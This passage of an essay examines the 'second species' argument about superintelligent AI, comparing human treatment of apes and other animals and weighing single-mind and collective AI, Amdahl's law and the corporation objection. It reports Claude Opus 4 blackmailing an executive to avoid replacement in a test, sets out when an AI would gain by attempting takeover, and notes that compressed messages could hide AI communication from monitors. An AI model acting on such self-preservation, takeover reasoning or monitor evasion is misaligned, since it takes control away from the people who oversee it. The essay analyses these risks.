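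The evidence about feedback is still mixed. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. If AI systems can do the engineering but people still have to judge the research, each round of improvement can go no faster than people can judge it.

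## What became of other species, and the question of motive

Even if an AI far more intelligent than humans gained control of humanity's future, we would need to know how it used that control before concluding, as the AI Impacts wiki does, that the future would lose most of its value. Humans have treated the species under their control in very different ways. Some species have almost disappeared, while others are far more numerous than their wild ancestors ever were.

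### Gorillas and chimpanzees

Most populations of gorillas and chimpanzees are shrinking. The table draws mainly on CITES's *Great Apes (Hominidae spp.)* (2018), a draft report for the treaty that regulates trade in endangered species. The figures for Grauer's and mountain gorillas come from Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026). The figure for western chimpanzees comes from surveys described in Mongabay's *Western chimpanzee numbers declined by more than 80 percent* (2017).

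| Ape | Estimated number | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Western lowland gorilla | About 362,000 in 2013 | Falling by about 2.7% a year |
| Grauer's gorilla | Fewer than 7,000 | Down about 60% in roughly 20 years |
| Mountain gorilla | More than 1,000 | Up from fewer than 620 in the 1980s |
| Cross River gorilla | Fewer than 250 adults | Unknown |
| Chimpanzee (all four subspecies) | About 330,000 to 460,000 | Falling overall; western chimpanzees fell by 80% from 1990 to 2014 |

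Even a slow decline can eliminate most of a population within a few generations. The conservation body IUCN (2016) assumed that western gorillas were declining by 2.56% a year. At that rate, a population loses more than 80% of its members in 66 years, or three gorilla generations, since 0.9744<sup>66</sup> is about 0.18.

Hardly any of the people responsible for the decline of gorillas want them to die out. Ordaz-Nemeth and Bazina (2026), in *The APES Atlas*, report that hunting is the most widespread threat across 70 gorilla sites, followed by logging, farming and mining. Hunters want meat to eat or sell, loggers want the trees, and farmers want the soil. *Status of Apes*, a chapter on industrial projects in ape habitats, adds that a project's indirect effects usually do more harm than its direct ones. For example, a mine might clear only a little forest, but its road lets hunters reach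 the rest.

Some gorillas have suffered from human conflicts that had nothing to do with them. After the Rwandan genocide and the Congo wars brought refugees, hunters and miners into the region, the number of Grauer's gorillas in one part of Kahuzi-Biega National Park fell from about 258 to 130. It rose again once the fighting ended, according to Mongabay's *Armed conflict, not Batwa people, biggest factor in decline of Grauer's gorillas* (2024). A conflict between AI systems could similarly harm people whom neither side meant to hurt.

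Every country with wild great apes bans killing or capturing them, but CITES describes enforcement as a major challenge in many of these countries. About 80% of the gorillas and chimpanzees in western equatorial Africa live outside protected areas, according to WWF's *Largest ever study of gorillas and chimpanzees finds more than expected*. So humans can decide to protect a species and still do it great harm, because enough people want other things more. An AI might likewise place some value on human survival but harm people in pursuit of something it valued more.

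Mountain gorillas have recovered because people worked hard to save them. Vets treat sick gorillas, rangers check on the animals every day, and three governments cooperate across their borders. Uganda gives nearby communities a share of what tourists pay to see the gorillas. The last full censuses, in 2015 and 2018, counted 1,063 mountain gorillas, and early results from a new census show further growth, according to Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026).

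This recovery still depends on what people want, and even the best-treated gorillas have no say in whether people keep protecting them. If a hectare of forest earned villagers $150 a year from tourism but would earn them $200 as a potato field (the numbers are invented), the tourist money alone would not save the forest. In the assessment that Senckenberg describes, mountain gorillas are at only 25% of full recovery, and recent gains could quickly reverse without continued protection.

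### Farm animals, dogs, rats and insects

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo compared very different species by the mass of carbon they contain. They estimated that livestock contain about 100 million tonnes of carbon, humans about 60 million and all wild mammals only about 7 million. Cattle, pigs and sheep are so numerous because they are useful to people.

A species can be numerous even if its members live badly. Farmers usually slaughter meat chickens at about six weeks old, though chickens can live for several years. If an AI kept billions of people alive for its own purposes, we could not conclude from their numbers that it was treating them well.

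A useful species can also stop being useful. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, when they pulled ploughs and wagons, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had replaced them. AI's early reliance on human workers gives people some protection, but that protection would end if machines took over the work.

Dogs and wolves are such close relatives that many biologists treat them as one species. There are an estimated 700 million to a billion dogs, and around a quarter of a million wolves. Wolves ate livestock, while dogs guarded it. Humans are about as far ahead of dogs in intelligence as of wolves, so the size of the gap cannot explain why the two fared so differently.

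Rats have done well despite centuries of human efforts to get rid of them, because they live on human food and waste and breed quickly enough to replace their losses. People can still exterminate them where the effort seems worthwhile. On South Georgia, conservationists dropped poison from helicopters and, in 2018, declared the island free of rats. Humans reproduce slowly, as gorillas do, so they could not rely on fast breeding, which is the rats' main defence.

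Insects and other land arthropods contain about three times as much carbon as humans. People pay little attention to most of them, but indifference can still be harmful. In German nature reserves, the total weight of flying insects caught in researchers' traps fell by more than three-quarters over 27 years. The causes are uncertain, though intensive farming nearby is a leading suspected cause.

Animals have generally fared worst when they occupied land people wanted and offered people little in return. Humans could be in that position with a powerful AI, since they occupy much of the planet's best land and use a lot of energy. Whether the AI would take the land and energy depends on how much it wanted them and whether it cared about people.

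AI Impacts offers a less bleak comparison, noting that powerful countries have rarely wiped out weaker ones and that most colonised countries eventually gained independence. But colonial powers often relied on local workers, and the people they ruled could learn to use the same weapons, laws and political ideas. Gorillas could not learn to use what humans developed, and it is unclear whether humans could learn to use what a superintelligence develops.

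### The drive to dominate

The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador think the comparison is flawed because it assumes that an intelligent machine would want control. In their 2019 Scientific American essay *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which leaves open what the goal is. Animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured those that survived and reproduced. AI systems did not evolve this way, so their intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

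LeCun and Zador support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. LeCun and Zador infer that the drive to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. In a passage quoted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), Pinker had similarly accused people who fear AI of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

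In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in every domain. According to The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he expects humans to remain in charge anyway, because AI systems will get their goals from people.

The elephants are good evidence that equally intelligent animals can differ greatly in how much they compete for status. But status had little to do with what happened to gorillas. A logger who destroys gorilla habitat wants timber, and might do the same even if he had never wanted to dominate anyone. LeCun and Zador therefore rule out one motive for taking control, but not the one that has harmed apes.

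Proponents of the second species argument usually rely on this other kind of motive. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a reply to LeCun, argues that agents that seek dominance usually do so to get something else they want. Money, computing power and freedom from interference would help with almost any goal. Russell's coffee-fetching machine has a reason to avoid being switched off even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

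An AI that has a reason to want more resources does not always have enough reason to try to take control. Suppose it could achieve 90% of its goal by cooperating with people, all of it by taking over, and none of it if it tried to take over and failed. Trying would make sense only if the chance of success were above 90%. But if its goal were so ambitious that people would let it achieve only 1%, any chance above 1% would be enough.

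LeCun and Zador's position is therefore strongest for systems that have modest goals and could not be confident of winning. A superintelligence might be so likely to succeed that even a modest goal would give it reason to take over. This reasoning leaves out any concern the AI might have for people, and such concern could make a takeover unattractive however likely it was to succeed. Whether an AI would have that concern depends on how people built it.

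Ngo observes that humans succeeded through a drive to survive and thrive as well as through intelligence, which gives LeCun and Zador some support. A brilliant AI that wanted nothing would probably achieve little, but it would also be hard to sell. Companies want agents that keep working on long tasks despite obstacles, so they have a commercial reason to train something like a drive into their products.

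Some AI systems have already behaved as if they had a survival instinct. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 worked for an invented company and read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In 96% of runs, the model tried to blackmail him. Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other options, and the model may have been imitating fiction about threatened machines, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But it casts doubt on the idea that only natural selection can produce such behaviour, because a system trained on human writing can pick up habits that evolution gave to the writers.

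### Training and domestication

The largest difference between the two cases is that apes had no influence over what humans would want, whereas people can try to shape what an AI wants. They choose its training data and which behaviour to reward. They can test it before release, examine its internal workings to some extent, and retrain or delete it. Human writing, which makes up much of the training data, contains a great deal about kindness and fairness, but also about ambition and conquest. The difference favours humans as long as their methods work.

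Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* compares AI to domestic animals. Breeders have selected dogs against aggression towards people for thousands of years, so most dogs are friendly. The article counts an animal as domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and AI still meets this standard. Developers decide which systems to build and release; GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. Customers mostly want systems that are helpful and harmless.

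The article discusses an opposing view from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who says that competition between companies and armed forces is itself a kind of natural selection and will favour selfish systems. The article accepts that selection can act on software but argues that people are doing the selecting. Both could be right about different pressures. A company might remove rude answers because customers complain, but keep a trait that makes its agents ruthless negotiators because customers profit from it.

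The article concedes that domestication is often incomplete. Dogs still bite occasionally and cattle struggle at slaughter, despite thousands of years of breeding. The article calls for AI developers to go further than breeders have and create systems with no instinct for self-preservation. Its model is a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that wants to be eaten and recommends the best cuts of its own body to diners.

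Darwin, quoted in the article, suggests why this may be difficult. He wrote that people can select "only on external and visible characters", while nature acts on the whole organism. AI training has a similar weakness when it rewards visible behaviour, because a system that values honesty and one that tells the truth only when it expects someone to check could behave identically in every test. Developers have an advantage over breeders if they can examine a model's internal workings and interpret what they find.

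Dogs never became more intelligent than their breeders. When a dog attacked somebody, people could kill it and breed from gentler ones. AI developers can similarly learn from failures while their systems are still weak enough to correct. They would need to get a system's goals right before it became powerful enough to resist correction.

AI Impacts lists a separate argument for existential risk that rests on this point. According to that argument, people will build highly competent agents without working out how to give them goals compatible with human welfare. The argument does not depend on the comparison with apes, which adds little to it because gorillas never tried to train humans to have particular goals.

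### A mother and her infant

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks, proposed a different comparison at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. He said the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it would care about people even after it became more powerful than them. He admitted that he did not know how to do this.

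Hinton's example shows that a large gap in ability can be compatible with devoted care. But we know why mothers care, and the reason does not apply to AI. In evolutionary biology, Hamilton's rule holds that natural selection favours helping a relative when

*rb* > *c*,

where *b* is the benefit to the relative, *c* is the cost to the helper, both measured in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For a mother and her child, *r* is one half, so selection favours help that benefits the child more than twice as much as it costs her. An AI has no genes in common with people, and developers would have to produce the same concern through training. Adoptive parents are somewhat encouraging here, because they show that this kind of care can extend to children who are not relatives.

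A baby doesn't really control its mother, though. It can make her get up at night by crying, but it can't stop her from taking it to be vaccinated. She responds because she cares about it, and when they disagree, she decides. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li disagreed with Hinton's framing and called for AI that would preserve human dignity and agency. Most mothers also want their children to grow up and make their own decisions, whereas humans might always be infants compared with a superintelligence.

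Other people take hope from Jane Goodall, who spent decades studying chimpanzees and campaigning for them. They argue that humans must choose what to care about because their time and attention are limited, and that a superintelligence could care about much more. Critics answer that Goodall's intelligence is not what made her unusual, since brilliant mathematicians do not generally become conservationists. Most people wish chimpanzees well but care more about other things. Greater attention would help a superintelligence notice what people need, but it would not determine what the superintelligence does when those needs conflict with its other goals.

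### Humans who serve ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that even an AI that reliably did what people wanted might be unsatisfactory if it were far beyond human understanding. He imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, so that humans do what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts. In seven short fictional memoirs, humans describe serving ants under different arrangements.

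| What the humans do | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Perform tasks ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They never develop science and cannot help when disease strikes |
| Maximise their satisfaction from killing anteaters | They farm anteaters and release them next to ant colonies |
| Study science in their spare time but keep to their usual tasks for the ants | They identify a deadly fungus, but the colonies still collapse |
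| Give information without acting directly | They cannot explain infectious disease to ants |
| Act on their own theories, but only in ways ants would recognise | They lead infected ants away but may not use an antifungal |
| Do anything except alter ant hills and other things ants hold sacred | They fill the galaxy with laboratories to protect ants, who can never leave Earth |
| Work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans do | A council argues endlessly about it and sends some ants travelling at nearly the speed of light |

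Each arrangement resembles a real proposal for AI. The fourth is like an AI that only answers questions, which would be safer in some ways but might leave people unable to use its knowledge. The second is like a badly chosen reward. People could have predicted the endings of many stories about bad rewards, but the ants could not have foreseen anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

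Conitzer recognises that his comparison is unrealistic, because ants did not create humans, as we would create AI, and could never have aligned them. He thinks this does not matter because he is asking what success would look like, not how to achieve it. But his comparison does depend on the size of the gap. Ants cannot grasp the idea of infection, while people who have never heard of bacteria can learn about them in an afternoon. If Deutsch is right that people can understand anything that can be explained, a helpful AI could describe its options to us and ask which we preferred.

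Conitzer doubts that we can be confident of this, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of human comprehension. The example is questionable, because physicists understand quantum mechanics well enough to design transistors and lasers, even though they still disagree about what it implies about reality. People might similarly learn to predict the results of an AI's plans without finding them intuitive.

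Conitzer's objections are weaker against AI that is only somewhat beyond us, or vastly better in only a few areas, and he thinks many alignment researchers implicitly have such systems in mind. For an AI that was to us as we are to ants, he suggests the answer may depend on whether there are objective moral facts. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them and act on them without detailed instructions. But people might not like what it discovered. He asks whether we would accept it if the right thing to do turned out to be letting humanity gradually go extinct and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

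## One mind or an organisation of many

Humans took control of other species as a large, quarrelsome population in which each person knew only a small part of what the group knew. AI systems could also become powerful as a population, though people who worry about superintelligence often picture a single agent with a single set of goals. A population of AI systems might rival human institutions sooner than a single mind could, and people would need different methods to control it.

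### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. The definitions in the table follow *Speed superintelligence*, *Collective superintelligence* and *Quality superintelligence*, three entries on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The last column applies each form to Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s after about seven years of work.

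| Form | Definition | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Does what a typical human mind can do, but much faster | A copy of Wiles running 10,000 times as fast would need about six hours |
| Collective | Many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any current cognitive system | 10,000 people like Wiles could try many approaches at once, but each approach would still have steps that depend on earlier ones |
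| Quality | At least as fast as a human mind, but qualitatively much more intelligent | One mathematician might see a short proof, if there is one, that no human would ever find |

Bostrom's simplest example of speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation (a detailed computer simulation of a human brain) running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes his estimate that an emulation 10,000 times as fast as a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. The outside world would seem almost to stand still to it. A teacup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like 75 minutes. An emulation that needed a laboratory result or a human reply would spend most of its time waiting.

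A collective superintelligence does best on work that divides into parts. Ten thousand translators can translate 10,000 books in the time one translator needs for one book. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, contrasts this kind of work with looking up a fact online. Someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find the fact in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

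On this reasoning, a fast mind could do anything that a comparable collective could, because it could do the members' jobs one after another. But a collective looks easier to build, because AI companies can already run thousands of copies of a model on separate chips, and nobody knows how to make one copy think thousands of times faster.

Quality is the hardest form to illustrate, because no human can give an example of a thought that is beyond all humans. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, running very fast for what felt like a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Presumably neither that dog nor a thousand dogs would. Bostrom thinks any of the three forms could eventually produce the others, for example if a fast mind used its time to design a better one.

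### The case for a fast organisation

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Ngo describes a "collective AGI" (artificial general intelligence), made up of many AIs that are each generally intelligent and work together roughly as people do. He argues that the problem for chimpanzees was humanity's collective intelligence, not any one clever human.

Ngo expects three processes to take AI from roughly human level to well beyond it. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a summary of his longer report, covers the first two in these terms:

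- **Copying.** Training a model takes far more computing than running it. If a company trains a model on 100,000 chips and each copy needs ten (the numbers are invented), the same chips can run 10,000 copies on the day training ends.
- **Learning from one another.** A copy that discovers something can tell the others, so they don't each have to rediscover it. This works only if the copies coordinate well enough to use what they are told.
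- **Improving successors.** The copies can help to design the next model.

In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview with Daniel Filan, Ngo suggested imagining 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists thinking 1,000 times as fast, with computers sped up to match. They would get through 500 years of thought in six months. He conceded that they would find it much harder to deal with the outside world.

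Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, combined all three of Bostrom's forms in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of a model, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Patel described a fully automated company in a 2025 essay. He thinks people overlook the advantages AIs would have from being digital. A company could copy its best engineer along with everything the engineer knows, or copy a whole team that already worked well together. A human chief executive has to rely on summaries, but an AI chief executive could have copies of itself read every report and speak to every customer, then pool what they had learned.

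In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects something more like an economy than a company, a model he calls comprehensive AI services. Separate systems would translate, design and plan, and one of the services would be developing new services. Together they could match a superintelligent agent's range of abilities without any such agent at the centre. The members of Ngo's collective would instead be generalists that could swap roles, and each might have large-scale goals of its own.

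Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, also take seriously the idea that general ability could appear in groups of AI agents with complementary skills before any single agent has it. If so, a safety test that examined each agent separately could miss it.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong", because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge accumulate, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy. Evans and colleagues expect eight billion people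 to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents or more. An agent facing a hard problem could split into copies, give each a subtask and combine their results.

The researchers also find something like a group debate inside single models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out their working before they answer, and in that working different perspectives question and check one another. Nobody trained the models to do this, but they did it more when developers rewarded them only for accuracy. After deliberately amplifying the debates, the researchers concluded that debating helps make the models accurate on hard problems.

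This is good evidence that debate improves reasoning, but it doesn't show that AI must be made up of many minds, since one model can apparently hold the debate by itself. The historical argument has a similar weakness. Human brains could not be copied or enlarged, so people who wanted to solve harder problems had to organise. AI developers can organise their models too, but they can also train a bigger model.

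### How much extra copies add

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, limits what a group can gain by dividing its work. Suppose a job takes one worker one unit of time. A fraction *p* of it can be divided among *N* workers, which takes *p*/*N*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The group therefore finishes faster than one worker by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

| Share of the job that can be divided | 10 copies | 100 copies | 10,000 copies |
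|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20.0 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50.3 times | 99.0 times |

Suppose a project would take one AI 100 weeks, and 95 weeks of the work can be divided among copies. With 10,000 copies, that part would take about an hour and a half, but the other five weeks would remain. If those five weeks are spent thinking, copies that ran 100 times as fast would finish them in about eight hours. If they are spent waiting for cells to grow, the project would still take five weeks.

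Amodei's forecast reflects a limit of this kind. He expected his country of geniuses to make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years, which is only about ten times faster, despite a vastly larger workforce. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup is what we would see if a tenth of the work could not be accelerated at all.

The law is less reassuring about control, because it concerns the time needed to finish one fixed job. Ten thousand copies could also do 10,000 separate jobs, and some of the jobs most useful for gaining power can be split among them almost perfectly. The copies could write a different message to each of a million people, or check a million computers for weaknesses, and rarely have to wait for one another.

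Amdahl's law also leaves out the time workers spend coordinating. Ten thousand workers form almost 50 million pairs, so they can't all talk to one another. If each manager oversees ten people, the organisation needs four levels of managers, and a worker's question takes eight steps to reach the top and come back with an answer. That is eight days at a day per step, or 80 seconds at ten seconds per step.

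The greatest advantage of a fast organisation may be that it can work out new policies as events happen. *Superintelligence 5* notes that companies and governments usually respond more slowly than the people in them. An employee of the American retailer Target can stop a shoplifter at once, but only because the company worked out its procedures long before. An organisation of fast AIs could debate a new policy while the shoplifter was still in the aisle.

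More minds may add little if the easy discoveries have already been made. In the discussion below the guide, Phil Goetz reports that he counted significant advances in four lists, and that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably grew by about as much, so total progress hardly changed. He blames the way science is organised, because researchers can't read most of what others publish. AIs that read faster would be less affected by this problem.

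Others in the discussion reply that discoveries have become harder. One physicist recalls that early work on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, took fairly simple experiments, while publishable work a few years later needed several perfectly aligned layers. If this growing difficulty is the main cause, AIs would face it too. Goetz's count is also unpublished and depends on what the compilers of the lists considered significant. Another participant questions whether progress would stay the same if science shrank back to its size in the 1700s.

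### Shared mistakes

Organisations also use many minds to catch one another's errors, and this works badly if everyone makes the same error. Suppose *N* copies each estimate the cost of a bridge and we average their answers. Each copy's error has variance σ<sup>2</sup>, a measure of how widely its answers scatter, and any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the total error is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each equal to *r*σ<sup>2</sup>. Dividing by *N*<sup>2</sup> gives the variance of the average:

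σ<sup>2</sup>(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) / *N*.

The average of *k* independent judges has variance σ<sup>2</sup>/*k*. Setting the two equal, we find that the copies are worth

*k* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent judges.

| Number of copies | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

If the errors of any two copies correlate at 0.3, a thousand copies, or a million, average out their errors only as well as about 3.3 independent judges. Ten people whose errors correlate at 0.1 would do better, if each person were as accurate as each copy. Copies of one model probably share many blind spots because they learned from the same data, and people share some because they read the same textbooks.

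The formula matters most for judgements that nobody can check quickly, such as whether a strategy will work. If the copies are looking for a mathematical proof that a computer can verify, one success is enough and the failures don't matter. An organisation could also make its copies less alike by giving them different information or extra training. But the copies are easy to coordinate because they are alike, so coordination becomes harder the more they differ.

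### What copying changes in an institution

Much of the work of human institutions is getting people with different aims and limited time to cooperate. An organisation made up of copies of one mind would have less of this work to do.

| Problem | What copying changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting interests | Copies that want the same outcome have no reason to compete for promotion or hide bad news | Copies that care about themselves can still conflict, and outsiders have their own interests |
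| Slow communication | Copies can exchange whole records, and perhaps memories | Someone has to decide what matters, and customers, suppliers and courts still work at human speed |
| Staff turnover | An organisation can keep its best expert indefinitely and make more of them | Knowledge goes out of date, and a newly trained replacement may have different goals |

Identical copies of a model can have the same goals and still conflict. Two copies that aim to cure malaria can divide the work without bargaining, but two copies that each aim to stay switched on will conflict if there are only enough chips for one. Developers would therefore have to know a model's goals, not just that its copies were identical, to predict whether the copies would cooperate.

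Faster communication would make a large difference. Suppose 10,000 copies each write 10,000 words a day. At the reading speed Epoch AI reports for current models, one copy could read that day's 100 million words in less than six hours. A person reading nonstop would need about nine months. The copy would still have to pick out the few reports that should change its plans, which takes judgement as well as speed.

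Copies may also be able to share skills directly. *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that AIs derived from one model will collaborate better than humans, because they understand one another's text and any extra training given to one can be applied to all. Participants in the discussion dispute how far this goes, since a model trained only on proteins may be unable to use an update from a model trained only on computer code. An organisation that divided its work among very different specialists, as Drexler expects, would therefore lose some of this advantage.

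A group of AIs would find it harder to replace its members than to keep them. If it trained a more capable successor, it would have to make sure the successor shared its goals, as human developers have to do now. The group might even delay the upgrade until it was confident of this.

### One mind with many hands

Someone who expects a single superintelligence could accept all of this and still say that such a group is hardly an organisation. Employees have their own families, reputations and consciences. A million copies that share goals and memories might do the work of a million people but have only one set of motives. Ngo told Filan that a large collection of AGIs would probably be little safer than one, because whether the copies are aligned with what people want depends on whether the first one is.

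Luisa Rodriguez, introducing her 2025 interview with Kokotajlo, warned that a handful of superintelligent systems would effectively control everything, including robot armies and the information people see. Those few systems could be running as billions of copies. In a comment on Ngo's essay, Donald Hobson proposed a test for whether two sets of computers contain one agent or two. If someone cut every cable between them and both sides kept working competently, there would be two. Copies of a model would count as separate agents under this test, but they might still pursue the same goal.

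Another objection is that some problems need a better mind, not just more minds. Ngo himself thinks that a human with a brain twice as large would be much more intelligent than two ordinary humans working together. A brain's parts develop together, and AI training similarly adjusts a whole model in response to one signal, so the parts of one large system fit together better than separate systems do. But he thinks groups have a compensating advantage, because they can redesign how they cooperate more easily than humans can redesign a brain. Hobson replied that many of the reasons brains are hard to modify do not apply to AI.

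Ngo's claim is hard to test because nobody has observed a person with a doubled brain. Bostrom points to isolated bands of hunter-gatherers, who can do far more than apes without belonging to a giant society. This is evidence that individual minds matter, though even a small band relies on inherited knowledge.

Grace gives an abstract example. Suppose several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Then human society can't solve one either, and the first AI to do so will surpass all of humanity while being only slightly better than the best human. Similarly, a thousand independent attempts will almost certainly produce a solution if each has a 1% chance of success, but not if each has no chance.

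People sometimes get around this limit by turning one very hard problem into many easier ones. Nobody could prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years, until Wiles did it using theories that other mathematicians had built. We don't know how many of the problems that matter for control can be broken up this way. If most can, an organisation of human-level AIs could eventually achieve much of what a quality superintelligence could, though perhaps not as quickly.

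### The corporation objection

Large organisations already far exceed individual abilities. Grace uses them to test the argument for existential risk from AI by replacing AI with corporations. Companies pursue goals because it makes money. Their goals differ from human welfare, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals we would like. Companies can do far more than individuals, and they gather resources. By the same reasoning, they should take control of the future and ruin it. Grace accepts that corporations cause real problems, but people do not generally regard those problems as a threat to human existence. She concludes that the argument proves too much.

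She also anticipates the replies that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in, and that corporations may not be smart enough or united enough in their goals. She says an argument about AI should then include these conditions as premises, so that a reader can check whether AI meets them.

Nate Soares answered that humans "can't stack into superintelligent corps", and that if they could, we would want to give the corporations good values too. His claim is convincing for tasks that depend on insight, because a company cannot combine a hundred average physicists into one Einstein. It is less convincing for tasks that can be divided up, since no individual could design and build an airliner. Bostrom's definition doesn't settle the matter, because it requires a collective superintelligence to outstrip every *current* system, which excludes any existing company, however capable.

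Other readers replied that corporations are now building advanced AI, so the argument might turn out to be right about them. This reply assumes that AI is dangerous, which is what Grace's test was meant to examine.

A better answer is that companies depend on people, and the East India Company shows both the strength and the limits of this answer. The company began as a group of London merchants, but by the early nineteenth century it ruled much of India with an army of more than 200,000, most of them Indian. A corporation can therefore take control of a large population without being superintelligent. But the company still depended on its soldiers and on the British state. Many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the following year the British government took over its territories.

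An organisation of AIs might have no soldiers who could mutiny and no clerks who could leak its plans. If so, Grace's objection becomes much weaker as AI replaces a company's employees, even if the company becomes no cleverer. The objection remains strong while humans do essential work, and while other organisations are powerful enough to intervene.

The AIs' combined capability matters as well. Grace notes that AIs which together were slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, whereas AIs as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could. They would also have to direct that capability at taking over. Even an enormous AI workforce might devote little thought to gaining power if most copies spent their time on the jobs people gave them.

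### More dangerous, or easier to govern

If humans gained control of other species largely through organisation, AIs that organise easily may be more dangerous than the argument from individual intelligence implies. Human-level AIs that cooperated quickly and rarely fell out might be dangerous even if they had no thoughts beyond human understanding. Humans needed many thousands of years to build large societies, while a company could start running thousands of copies of an AI in a day.

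Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, has argued that AGIs could make much larger organisations practical, because shared values would remove most of the difficulty of coordinating. Ngo doubts that this advantage would decide who came out ahead, because he expects differences in intelligence between AGIs to matter more. He also asks how anyone could trust one AGI enough to give it all of their resources. And if every AGI in a country obeyed the same person, adopting them would amount to making that person a dictator, which others would resist. People might still hand over their resources gradually, without ever deciding to give them all up.

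Evans and colleagues are more hopeful about governing AI through institutions. Developers train models partly by having people rate their answers. The researchers compare this to a parent correcting a child and think it cannot scale to billions of agents. They prefer "institutional alignment", in which rules and roles keep agents in check. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge or an attorney has to do, whoever holds the position. In the same way, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's AI could check the risk assessments of another branch of government.

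A group of AIs might also be easier to monitor than a single model. Ngo hopes that the AIs will have to exchange messages in a standard language, which people could follow more easily than a model's inner workings. People could make monitoring easier by limiting how much the AIs send one another. Hobson objects that this limit might encourage the AIs to compress their messages, and well-compressed messages look like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the code.

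Correcting an organisation could be harder than inspecting it. Developers can retrain a single model on a new objective, but with a group they have to work out which members deserve credit for a result. In Ngo's example, an agent starts to learn a useful skill but gets in the others' way, so the group's reward falls and the agent learns to stop trying. He expects a group to pursue goals less single-mindedly than one equally capable AGI, because its members may work towards different ends. But competition among them could make the whole group behave more dangerously, just as competition between companies has made humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

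Checks and balances depend on the parties being different. Suppose an auditor misses 10% of serious faults. Three auditors who err independently will together miss only 0.1%, but three copies that miss the same faults will still miss 10%. Copies with the same hidden goals might also protect one another. Drexler argues that collusion between superintelligent systems is fragile and easily disrupted, which is most plausible when the systems differ in training, information and tasks. An institution built from one company's model would have few of these differences, however many roles it contained.

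People could fill some of the roles. Ngo told Filan that the best outcome would be for intelligence to rest with some combination of humans and AIs. He expects AIs to take on more and more of the thinking, and he doubts that developers could prevent this by technical means. Regulators or governments would have to decide where it should stop.

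## What groups of AI agents have shown

The case for a fast organisation of AIs assumes that the AIs would work well together. Researchers can now test this assumption on groups of AI agents, programs in which a language model plans, uses tools and acts over many steps. Companies have also begun to use such groups for real work.

### Teams on a fixed budget

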